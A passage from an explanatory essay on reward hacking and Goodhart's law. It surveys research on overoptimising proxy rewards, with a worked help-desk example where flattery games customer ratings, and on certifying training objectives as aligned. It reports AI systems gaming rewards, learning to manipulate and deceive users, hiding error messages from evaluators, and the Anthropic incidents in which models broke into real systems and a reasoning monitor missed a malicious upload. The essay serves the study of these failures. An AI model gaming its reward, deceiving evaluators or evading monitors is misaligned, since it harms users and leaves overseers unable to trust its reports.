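| 0.05 | 49% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The rating goes up at every step. The chance of a solved problem peaks just below 0.72, near $\beta=0.115$, and drops below its starting value at about $\beta=0.061$. At first, most of the probability moves from the scripted reply to the careful and thorough ones, which are better by both measures. Flattery is initially too rare to have much effect, but it has the highest rating, so its probability grows fastest.

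Researchers call this rise and fall *overoptimisation* and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify when the measure fails or how much damage follows. Several papers have tried to answer these questions mathematically, and their answers differ because they make different assumptions about the proxy's errors.

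### Proxies that start out good

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) requires a proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the target over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The definition takes this form because designers usually picture some normal range of behaviour and pick a measure that tracks the goal within it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower target return than the reference policy.

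The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases such as the negative of the target, which would hurt the target if maximised but which nobody would call a proxy. The help desk's ratings are hackable in this sense because they have a correlation of 0.85 with the chance of a solved problem, yet constant flattery solves only 20% of problems, compared with 62% under the reference policy. Without the flattering reply, the ratings are not hackable in this sense, although they still form a hackable pair with the target under the stricter definition discussed earlier. The new threshold is lenient, however, since a proxy that raised the share of problems solved from 62% to 63% would pass even though 90% was possible.

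The definition leads to a lower bound on what happens to the target. Let $J$ be the target return, $\tilde J$ the proxy return, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right).$$

To see where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ comes from, we can rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the target plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover that is uncorrelated with the target. The leftover has mean 0 under the reference policy, but a new policy can raise its mean by favouring replies with a large leftover. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most the standard deviation of the ratio of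 new to old probabilities. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the square of that standard deviation.

The bound is tight in the help desk example. With $\beta=0.1$, $\chi^2$ is 2.0 and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 0.70, while the true rate is 0.71. With $\beta=0.05$, $\chi^2$ is 23.6 and the guarantee falls to 0.52, while the true rate is 0.53. The company could calculate these guarantees without checking any conversations from the new policy. But it would need to know the correlation $r$, which it could easily misestimate. A sample of 100 conversations may well contain no flattery, and the estimate would then be about 0.999.

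KL divergence is much less sensitive than $\chi^2$ divergence to replies that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy flatters in one conversation in 100, a policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of 4.6 from it and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 99. If the reference policy flattered in one conversation in a million, the figures would be 13.8 and about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the two policies reach each state, instead of only how they act there. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons give the same result for a chatbot that answers once, but they will differ for systems that work over many steps.

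The experiments cover five settings. The traffic simulation has total commute time as its target and average speed as its proxy. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely. The pandemic proxy leaves out political consequences, and the diabetes proxy gives the cost of insulin more weight than health. For language models, a large reward model stands in for the target and a small one is the proxy. In the last setting, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The table gives the median target score over five runs, and higher is better.

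| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
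| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every proxy correlated with its target under the reference policy, but optimising any of them without a penalty made the true reward far worse. The usual KL penalty prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic setting and none in the glucose setting. The $\chi^2$ penalty improved on the reference policy in all five settings, though for language models its advantage over KL was only 0.13, which is within the variation between runs. The results overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the table uses the best strength for each one, and identifying it requires the true reward. One entry is missing because Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack the large reward model as well, so they didn't train a language model on it.

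### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with a list of attributes. People always prefer more of each, but a resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once. The system increases a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and eventually pushes it as high as the constraint allows.

If the system settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

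Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the proxy counts only revenue and quality. Utility starts at 16. Optimising the proxy first raises it to 20, when all four attributes reach 5, because revenue and quality started out low. If the system continues until diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and quality reach 7.1 each and utility drops to 14.1, below where it began.

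The loss here is modest because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses under any proxy that omits an attribute and increases with the ones it includes. Optimising such a proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that extreme trade-offs are always bad. Formally, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This typically holds because of diminishing returns. If each extra point of revenue always reduced well-being by exactly one point, and people valued the two equally, the system could trade well-being for revenue forever without lowering total utility.

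For the help desk, the theorem is relevant to qualities the table leaves out, such as whether the system misleads customers about the warranty. If honesty about the warranty lowers the system's rating, training will sacrifice honesty. The argument doesn't apply if honesty and ratings don't compete, and the theorem can't establish whether they do. Its assumption that everything competes for one resource seems more natural for a recommender's screen space than for truthfulness.

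Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to keep optimising a proxy from harming the goal. The proxy is safe if the system can leave every attribute it omits unchanged, though this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. People can also keep revising the proxy to cover what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as changes are small and the system never destroys resources for no gain in the proxy. If the system might destroy resources in this way, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

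### How large can the proxy's errors get?

Other work studies the distribution of the error rather than its causes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus an error, $M=G+\xi$, and model optimisation as keeping only the candidates with the highest values of $M$. The effect of stricter selection on $G$ depends on the error's *tail*, which describes how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

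Suppose a proxy score is the sum of an answer's true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an independent error. If the error has the same normal distribution, expected quality is 1.5 at a score of 3 and 5 at a score of 10, so stricter selection always helps. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected quality falls from 1.0 at a score of 3 to 0.4 at 10 and 0.04 at 100. A very large error is then much more likely than very high quality, so an extreme score is probably the result of a large error.

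El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. With a goal between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed error, the expected goal rises as optimisation increases, then stays constant. With a power-law error, which has a heavier tail, it rises and then falls towards the average of unselected candidates. If goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

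They derive a rough safety rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy has a correlation $\rho$ with the goal, keeping a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half the candidates for $\rho=0.9$ and 14% for $\rho=0.99$. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is sometimes far too cautious. In one of their examples, it would allow selecting the top 1 in 256, but selection becomes harmful only at about 1 in 4 million because the goal also has a power-law tail.

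*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this problem. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy's error exceeds any number $t$ above 1 with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy can choose answers with errors above 10,000 in 0.1% of cases. This raises the average proxy score by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.02. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, an increase of 10 would require a KL divergence of 50. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore reach any average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and its true quality hardly changes. The paper calls this result catastrophic, meaning only that the system ends up no better than it started.

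But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and the proxy is exactly right except for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, where its error is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting only the top scorers yields average quality.

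Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores for text written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. In a separate search for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 for a gain of about 0.02. These reward models seem to be light-tailed, though a stronger search might find a worse sequence. If they are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why language models deteriorate when developers optimise such rewards too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that large errors tend to go with low quality, as in the help desk example, where the reply with the most inflated rating is also the least useful.

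Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the measure, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this case benign, although the correlation between measure and goal among the selected candidates still fades to zero. When the error is instead heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises, and it falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. The rule that heavier tails are worse therefore holds only under independence.

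Feedback between a system and its users can create this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users grow attached to whatever it has shown them, and evaluated it with a test that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the best test result scored 986 on the goal, while the best goal score of any version was 56,539.

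### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a small, systematic error in a proxy can ruin the outcome, as shown by the earlier example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, in which an agent stops at an instrumental goal. The example has three states. The agent gets no reward in the common state, and each attempt to move from there to the instrumental goal succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. At the instrumental goal, the agent loses 1 point at every step and can either stay or move on to the final goal, which gives $M$ points and returns the agent to the common state.

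With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that always moves on needs 102 steps per cycle on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points at the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the final reward. The full cycle then earns 105 proxy points, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

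Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect. Yet the proxy that gives 5 points has a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward under the policy that always moves on. The failure depends on how long the agent has to wait. With a proxy reward of $M/20$, it occurs only if $\varepsilon$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below 1/19. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the full cycle would earn 8.75 proxy points per step, and the agent would behave as intended.

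The general theorem concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward an agent can expect from there. For any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a share just over 2% is enough, because the instrumental goal's value is 97 points higher than the common state's and this outweighs its lower reward.

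Such mixtures can easily arise from human feedback. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success, but the standard method of learning a reward assumes that they judge only the reward within each clip. The paper proves that if people compare single steps by where they lead, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, up to a constant, even with unlimited data. Using those values as potentials for reward shaping would have been harmless, because potential shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

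The paper proves its theorem only for the three-state example, but it cites a similar failure in a real experiment. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Reaching the key would have completed the level and ended the proxy reward.

### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in language models. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and other reward models learned from its preferences. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold score rose and then fell. The formula for reinforcement learning was

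$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is gone at $d=e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence that wipes out the gain is therefore $e^2\approx7.4$ times the divergence at the peak. At the help desk this ratio is only about 3, so the formula isn't a general law about proxies.

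*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't establish which formula is best.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work had varied without finding a clean rule. They model each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most $K$, and $M$ comparisons are available, the gain in true reward is at most

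$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference policy helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithmic term, at which point the comparisons contain no more information to exploit.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, and fitted better than curves in which gains grow linearly or with the square root of the number of comparisons. Under this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful KL budget but raises the attainable gain by only 41%, leaving aside constants.

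The law covers errors that come from having too few comparisons. In these experiments the gold model both supplied the preferences and defined the target, so more data always brought the proxy closer to the target. The help desk has a different problem, because its customers really do prefer flattery. A budget that grows with the data would only allow more of it.

Other recent measurements don't show the familiar hump. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 at step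 45, so a limit based on that figure would have had to be extremely strict. (Training software often averages KL over tokens, in which case the divergence for a whole answer would be much larger.)

An overall success rate can also hide the damage from optimising a proxy. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a visual reward succeeded at their tasks more often while one kind of failure became more common. Both measurements came from the simulator's record of events, independently of the reward.

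*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is imperfect isn't enough to predict how the true reward will change as the proxy is optimised harder. It describes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues from 2025, in which the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Can the turning point be found in advance?

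Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell at what point optimisation starts to do harm. The effect of further optimisation depends on the distribution of the gap between goal and proxy, which nobody can know because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and conclude that there must be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

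Their claim is correct if the developers can see only the proxy. Suppose flattery solved 95% of problems instead of 20%. The ratings and reference probabilities would all stay the same, but the success rate would keep rising as $\beta$ fell instead of eventually declining. No analysis of the ratings could distinguish this help desk from the original one.

But a goal that nobody can write down may still be possible to check case by case. The company has no formula for whether a problem was solved, yet it can phone customers and ask. If it followed up 5,000 conversations from the reference policy, about 50 would contain flattery, which is enough to estimate flattery's success rate at 20%, give or take 11 points. The company could then reweight the results by $e^{\text{proxy}/\beta}$ to predict the success rate for each $\beta$ before training anything. The uncertainty in flattery's success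 rate would make the prediction for $\beta=0.05$ uncertain by roughly 5 points, which is precise enough to show that $\beta=0.1$ is better.

This method fails when the harmful behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample. If flattery started at one conversation in a million, 5,000 calls would almost certainly miss it. The success rate would climb to 0.87 at $\beta=0.02$, and every check up to then would support optimising further, but at $\beta=0.01$ the rate would drop to 0.22. Maier and colleagues' warning is most convincing for behaviour this rare, and for goals that people can't judge reliably even in single cases.

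Their case for strong Goodhart as the default is weaker. The theorems they rely on describe particular distributions in the limit of extreme selection. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that goal and error are independent, a bounded goal ends at the average of unselected candidates even in the harmful cases. Unlimited harm appears only in an example they built by giving the worst outcomes the heaviest-tailed errors. The theorems don't establish that errors in real systems usually take this form, though those errors may well depend on the goal.

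It also isn't clear where the proposed limit should go. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity to leave a safety margin, but if the turning point is unknown, we can't tell how large that margin is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave the choice of a practical stopping rule open for the same reason. The $\chi^2$ bound partly addresses this because it limits the possible loss without locating the turning point, but it requires a reliable estimate of how well the proxy and the target correlate under the reference policy.

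## Can a training objective be certified as aligned with human interests?

The results on overoptimisation treat the target as a number and bound how much of it a company can lose. But some outcomes are unacceptable, and a designer may only want assurance that training will not lead to them. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) bases its definition of alignment on this idea.

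### Objectives whose best policies are acceptable

Their definition starts with an *alignment verifier* $R_a$. This is a function that takes a course of events, meaning a sequence of states of the world, and returns 1 if the events are acceptable to humans and 0 if they are not. A probability distribution $P$ over courses of events is *$\delta$-aligned* if

$$P[R_a(\bar s)=1]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\bar s$ is a course of events drawn from $P$. Every policy, combined with the way the world works, produces such a distribution. A reward is an *$(\epsilon,\delta)$-aligned objective* if every policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible produces a $\delta$-aligned distribution. Here $\epsilon$ allows for imperfect training and $\delta$ for occasional bad outcomes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that informal accounts of the alignment problem amount to setting both to zero,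 so that no optimal policy may ever lead to a catastrophe.

The definition does not depend on how the reward ranks mediocre policies or on how well an acceptable policy does on the target. It covers only the objective (what safety researchers call outer alignment), not whether training finds a near-optimal policy.

Suppose the help desk's verifier rejects flattering replies and accepts the other three. Constant flattery has the highest average rating, so it is within $\epsilon$ of the best for every $\epsilon$, but the verifier rejects all of its replies. The raw ratings therefore fail for every $\epsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1.

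Now suppose the company subtracts 0.2 from the rating of every flattering reply. The rating for flattery drops to 0.70, below the thorough reply's 0.75. A policy that flatters with probability $f$ then has an average score of at most $0.75-0.05f$, so it is within 0.01 of the best only if $f$ is at most 0.2. The penalised ratings are therefore $(0.01,0.2)$-aligned. This guarantee is weak because it allows a policy to flatter one customer in five, while the reference policy flatters only one in a hundred. A larger penalty strengthens it. With a penalty $c$ above 0.15, a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best can flatter at most a fraction $\epsilon/(c-0.15)$ of customers, so for $\epsilon=0.01$, a penalty of $c=1.15$ limits flattery to 1%.

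Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a large enough penalty makes almost any reward aligned. Replacing $R$ with $R+c(R_a-1)$ leaves the reward for acceptable events unchanged and subtracts $c$ for unacceptable ones. If at least one policy is always acceptable, a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal can score at most $\epsilon$ below it, so its probability of unacceptable events is at most $(\text{range}(R)+\epsilon)/c$. They call this trivial because the hard part is writing the verifier as a computer program.

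An approximate verifier may not be enough. Suppose the company uses a classifier to detect flattery. If the classifier misses 5% of flattering replies at random, the average penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.19, which makes little difference. But if it always misses one kind of flattery, the system can use that kind and receive the full rating of 0.90. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because the penalty never applies to those replies.

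### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then argue that their own definition is too broad. Suppose engineers design a good reward for self-driving cars, and millions of the cars go on sale and work as intended. Professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. If the verifier rejects courses of events with social unrest, and unrest has a probability above $\delta$, the reward counts as misaligned. By the same standard, the combustion engine was misaligned because of climate change. They conclude that a definition under which nearly every technology is unsafe does not help identify what is dangerous about AI.

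They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. In *strategic* misalignment, the system changes the distribution of events in the world to increase its reward. In *agnostic* misalignment, the harm is a later side effect that played no part in the optimisation. Their example of strategic misalignment is a fleet of cars that keeps learning on the road, with a reward for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping up with the speed limit. The cars all stop, and once the passengers get out, they lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed. Their reward is close to its maximum because it doesn't depend on carrying passengers. Their examples of agnostic misalignment include binge viewing, which they attribute to Netflix's recommendations.

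To formalize this distinction, they introduce a *buffered environment*, essentially a simulator with the same observations and actions as the real world but its own set of states. They call a learner *$\delta$-non-strategic* if it trains entirely inside such a simulator and its final policy produces a $\delta$-aligned distribution of simulated events. They classify any harm the policy then causes in the real world as a side effect or malicious use.

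This formal definition differs considerably from the verbal one. It doesn't refer to intentions, or to whether training changed the distribution of events. It also doesn't require the simulator to resemble reality, and the less a simulator represents, the easier the definition is to satisfy. If a help-desk simulator recorded the length of each chat but not its content, a learner that constantly flattered users would satisfy the definition. If a simulator has only one state and that state is acceptable, every learner is non-strategic.

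### The proof that learning from data is non-strategic

The paper's first theorem is that "learning from data" is non-strategic. This category covers supervised, unsupervised and self-supervised learning, in which a model $h$ learns from examples $(x,y)$ drawn from a fixed distribution. The proof treats prediction as a simple reinforcement-learning problem. The simulator's state is a randomly chosen training example $(x,y)$. The model observes $x$, its action is the prediction $h(x)$, and the reward is minus the loss.

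The choice of model does not affect which example the simulator selects. Since the verifier checks only states, it receives the same distribution of $(x,y)$ whichever model training selects. If that distribution was aligned before training, it is still aligned afterwards.

The argument is valid, but only because the verifier does not take the predictions as input. Suppose the help desk trains a model on customers' messages $x$ and good human replies $y$. A model that flatters everyone leaves both $x$ and $y$ unchanged, so it passes. So does a model that gives dangerous advice, or one selected for the *highest* loss. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that a model's outputs are harmless. The paper defines the verifier over states alone and claims that this loses no generality, which is true if a state can include a record of what the agent did. But the states in this proof leave out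 the prediction, and the argument fails if we add it.

The theorem does establish that a learner can't improve its score on a fixed data set by changing the examples. That is a difference from reinforcement learning, but it is a much weaker claim than the summary in Shalev-Shwartz's slides about this work, *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, which describe learning from data as simply "safe".

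Real data sets often don't stay fixed. A recommender system influences what viewers watch and come to like, and its operators then retrain it on the viewers' choices. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of feedback in a toy model of content recommendation. They found that strong meta-learners, which are algorithms that adjust how another algorithm learns, improved their performance by changing the distribution of users. Binge viewing may therefore not be agnostic, depending on whether the training process benefits from the changes that its recommendations cause in viewers.

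Little of the theorem's reassurance applies to current language models. It covers their initial training on a fixed body of text, but developers then train the same models with reinforcement learning and use them as agents, whose actions change the states they encounter next. By 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua were using one formula to describe pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

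The 2020 paper warned of this development. It describes a company that builds a decent product from data, releases it, and continues to train it on its experience with users, which would need no new scientific advance. In one example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy learns that they are happier when it manipulates them into a life of carelessness. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested a scenario close to this by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, so the evidence so far supports the 2020 paper's warning more than its reassurance. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

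### Certifying a policy by sampling

The second theorem concerns reinforcement learning in a simulator. A human looks at independent samples of what the trained policy does there. If the true share of unacceptable events is above $\delta$, the chance that all $m$ samples are acceptable is at most

$$(1-\delta)^m\le e^{-\delta m}.$$

To reduce this chance to $\nu$, we need $m=\log(1/\nu)/\delta$ samples. With $\nu=0.05$, 300 approvals in a row certify a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million approvals. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer.

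The theorem requires every sample to pass, so good policies often fail. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of passing 300 samples without a rejection. The company could allow one rejection, but would then need 473 samples for the same 1% guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the company chose the policy before looking at the samples. If it tests 100 policies that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about five will pass by luck. To have less than a 5% chance of passing any bad policy, it would need 760 samples for each.

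Even a successful test certifies only the policy tested, not the objective. An objective is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-aligned only if *every* near-optimal policy for it is acceptable, but the test samples from only one. If the company retrains the system on the same reward, it gets a different policy and has to repeat the test.

The certificate also applies only to the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) had argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. A new policy might, with probability one in a hundred million, do something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model how those drivers react, and its accuracy on the old policy is no evidence that it does.

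Testing on real roads avoids this problem but takes an enormous amount of driving. According to the 2017 paper, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and an acceptable car should be a thousand times safer. The paper estimates that supporting the claim that a car is this safe would take around 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after any change to the planning software. By the formula above, 95% confidence would take three times as much driving, even if no fatal accidents occurred.

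Simulators are useful partly because mistakes made in them are supposed to be harmless. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described four incidents in 2026 in which they were not. During cybersecurity tests, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it, and they broke into other organisations' real systems. The company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. The sampling theorem assumes that tests are representative of how a model will behave in use, but Anthropic considers designing such tests an open research problem.

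### What a reviewer cannot see

The sampling theorem relies on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' *human validator assumption*, which is that a person who watches a simulated course of events can tell whether it is acceptable.

More samples can compensate for reviewers' random mistakes. If reviewers miss a share $q$ of the failures at random, the required number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, so reviewers who miss nine failures out of ten would need 3,000 samples instead of 300. But if they always miss a certain kind of failure, no number of samples is enough to detect it.

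In the paper's example of such a failure, the chatbot makes people happy by gradually lowering their intelligence. The simulator's states don't include anyone's intelligence, and each conversation looks cheerful, so a reviewer would approve them all. The paper calls this kind of failure the "matrix problem", after the film, and compares it to the theory that lead in pipes and dishes slowly impaired Rome's ruling class. It leaves open when the assumption holds, but predicts that developers will be able to establish it only in narrow applications.

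Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a related problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the human evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best under that belief. Reinforcement learning from such feedback favours policies whose results look good to the evaluator. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A log with no errors might mean that the assistant changed nothing, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error messages. If the user interprets clean logs optimistically, the assistant learns to hide errors.

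They prove that, if the same state always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of two things. It may make its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), or it may sacrifice real performance to make a good impression (overjustification). Asking the same evaluator to approve samples from such a policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because training has optimised exactly what the evaluator can see. If the evaluator sees only the logs, for example, even three million approvals would certify only that the logs are clean, and the software might still not work.

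Lang and colleagues show that developers who know the evaluator's beliefs exactly can sometimes work out the true return of every course of events, up to a constant. In other cases, several return functions fit the feedback equally well, and optimising the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

Reviewing millions of samples would in practice require automated reviewers, which can have their own blind spots. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor had concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

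### Guarantees from a model of the world

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, replace the yes-or-no verifier with a measure of social welfare. Each person assigns a number to every state of society, a formula combines these numbers, and an aligned agent maximises the expected discounted total $\mathcal W$. A policy $\pi$ is *probably approximately aligned* if, in any given state $s$,

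$$\mathcal W^{\pi}(s)\ge \max_{\pi'}\mathcal W^{\pi'}(s)-\varepsilon$$

holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is a limit on regret, and it is more demanding than avoiding unacceptable events.

They prove that such a policy exists if the planner has an accurate enough *world model*, which predicts how each action will change society. The KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes must be below

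$$\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta\mathcal W^2}$$

for every state and action, where $\Delta\mathcal W$ is the range of possible welfare. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and we accept a loss of a tenth of that range. The limit is then about 0.0000001. For a fifty-fifty event, the predicted probability would have to be correct to within about 0.025 percentage points. The amount of calculation is also out of the question. With two available actions and a perfect world model, the planning method in their proof would need on the order of $10^{700}$ simulated steps.

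Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that such policies are unlikely to be practical, so they also define a weaker property. A policy is *safe* if, with high probability, each of its actions leaves society in a state from which some policy could still achieve an expected welfare of at least $\omega$. A filter can enforce this on any system, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. The filter estimates the total welfare achievable after each action, subtracts the most that the action could contribute immediately, and blocks the action if the remainder is too low. The property guarantees only that a good future remains possible, so the system may still fail to choose it.

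The filter must also allow for errors in the world model. If $\gamma=0.9$, as before, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to an event whose true probability is 60%, the allowance for error is about twice the range of possible welfare, so the filter blocks every action.

The human validator assumption reappears here in another form, since people must be able to observe and evaluate whole states of society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a limitation, along with the assumption that preferences never change. Rare problems also remain just as hard to find. If welfare is defined as that of the worst-off person, a poll of 1,000 people out of a million has a 99.9% chance of missing that person, so their theorems exclude this measure.

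### Guarantees from a model of the agent

The sampling theorem requires many samples because it assumes nothing about how behaviour in one situation relates to behaviour in another. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) show how much a stronger assumption can reduce the testing needed. They call a policy *$\epsilon$-value aligned* if its regret under the human's reward is at most $\epsilon$ from every state, and look for a short "driver's test" that verifies this. Their main results assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning it perfectly optimises some reward of its own. For most of their tests, this reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the human knows.

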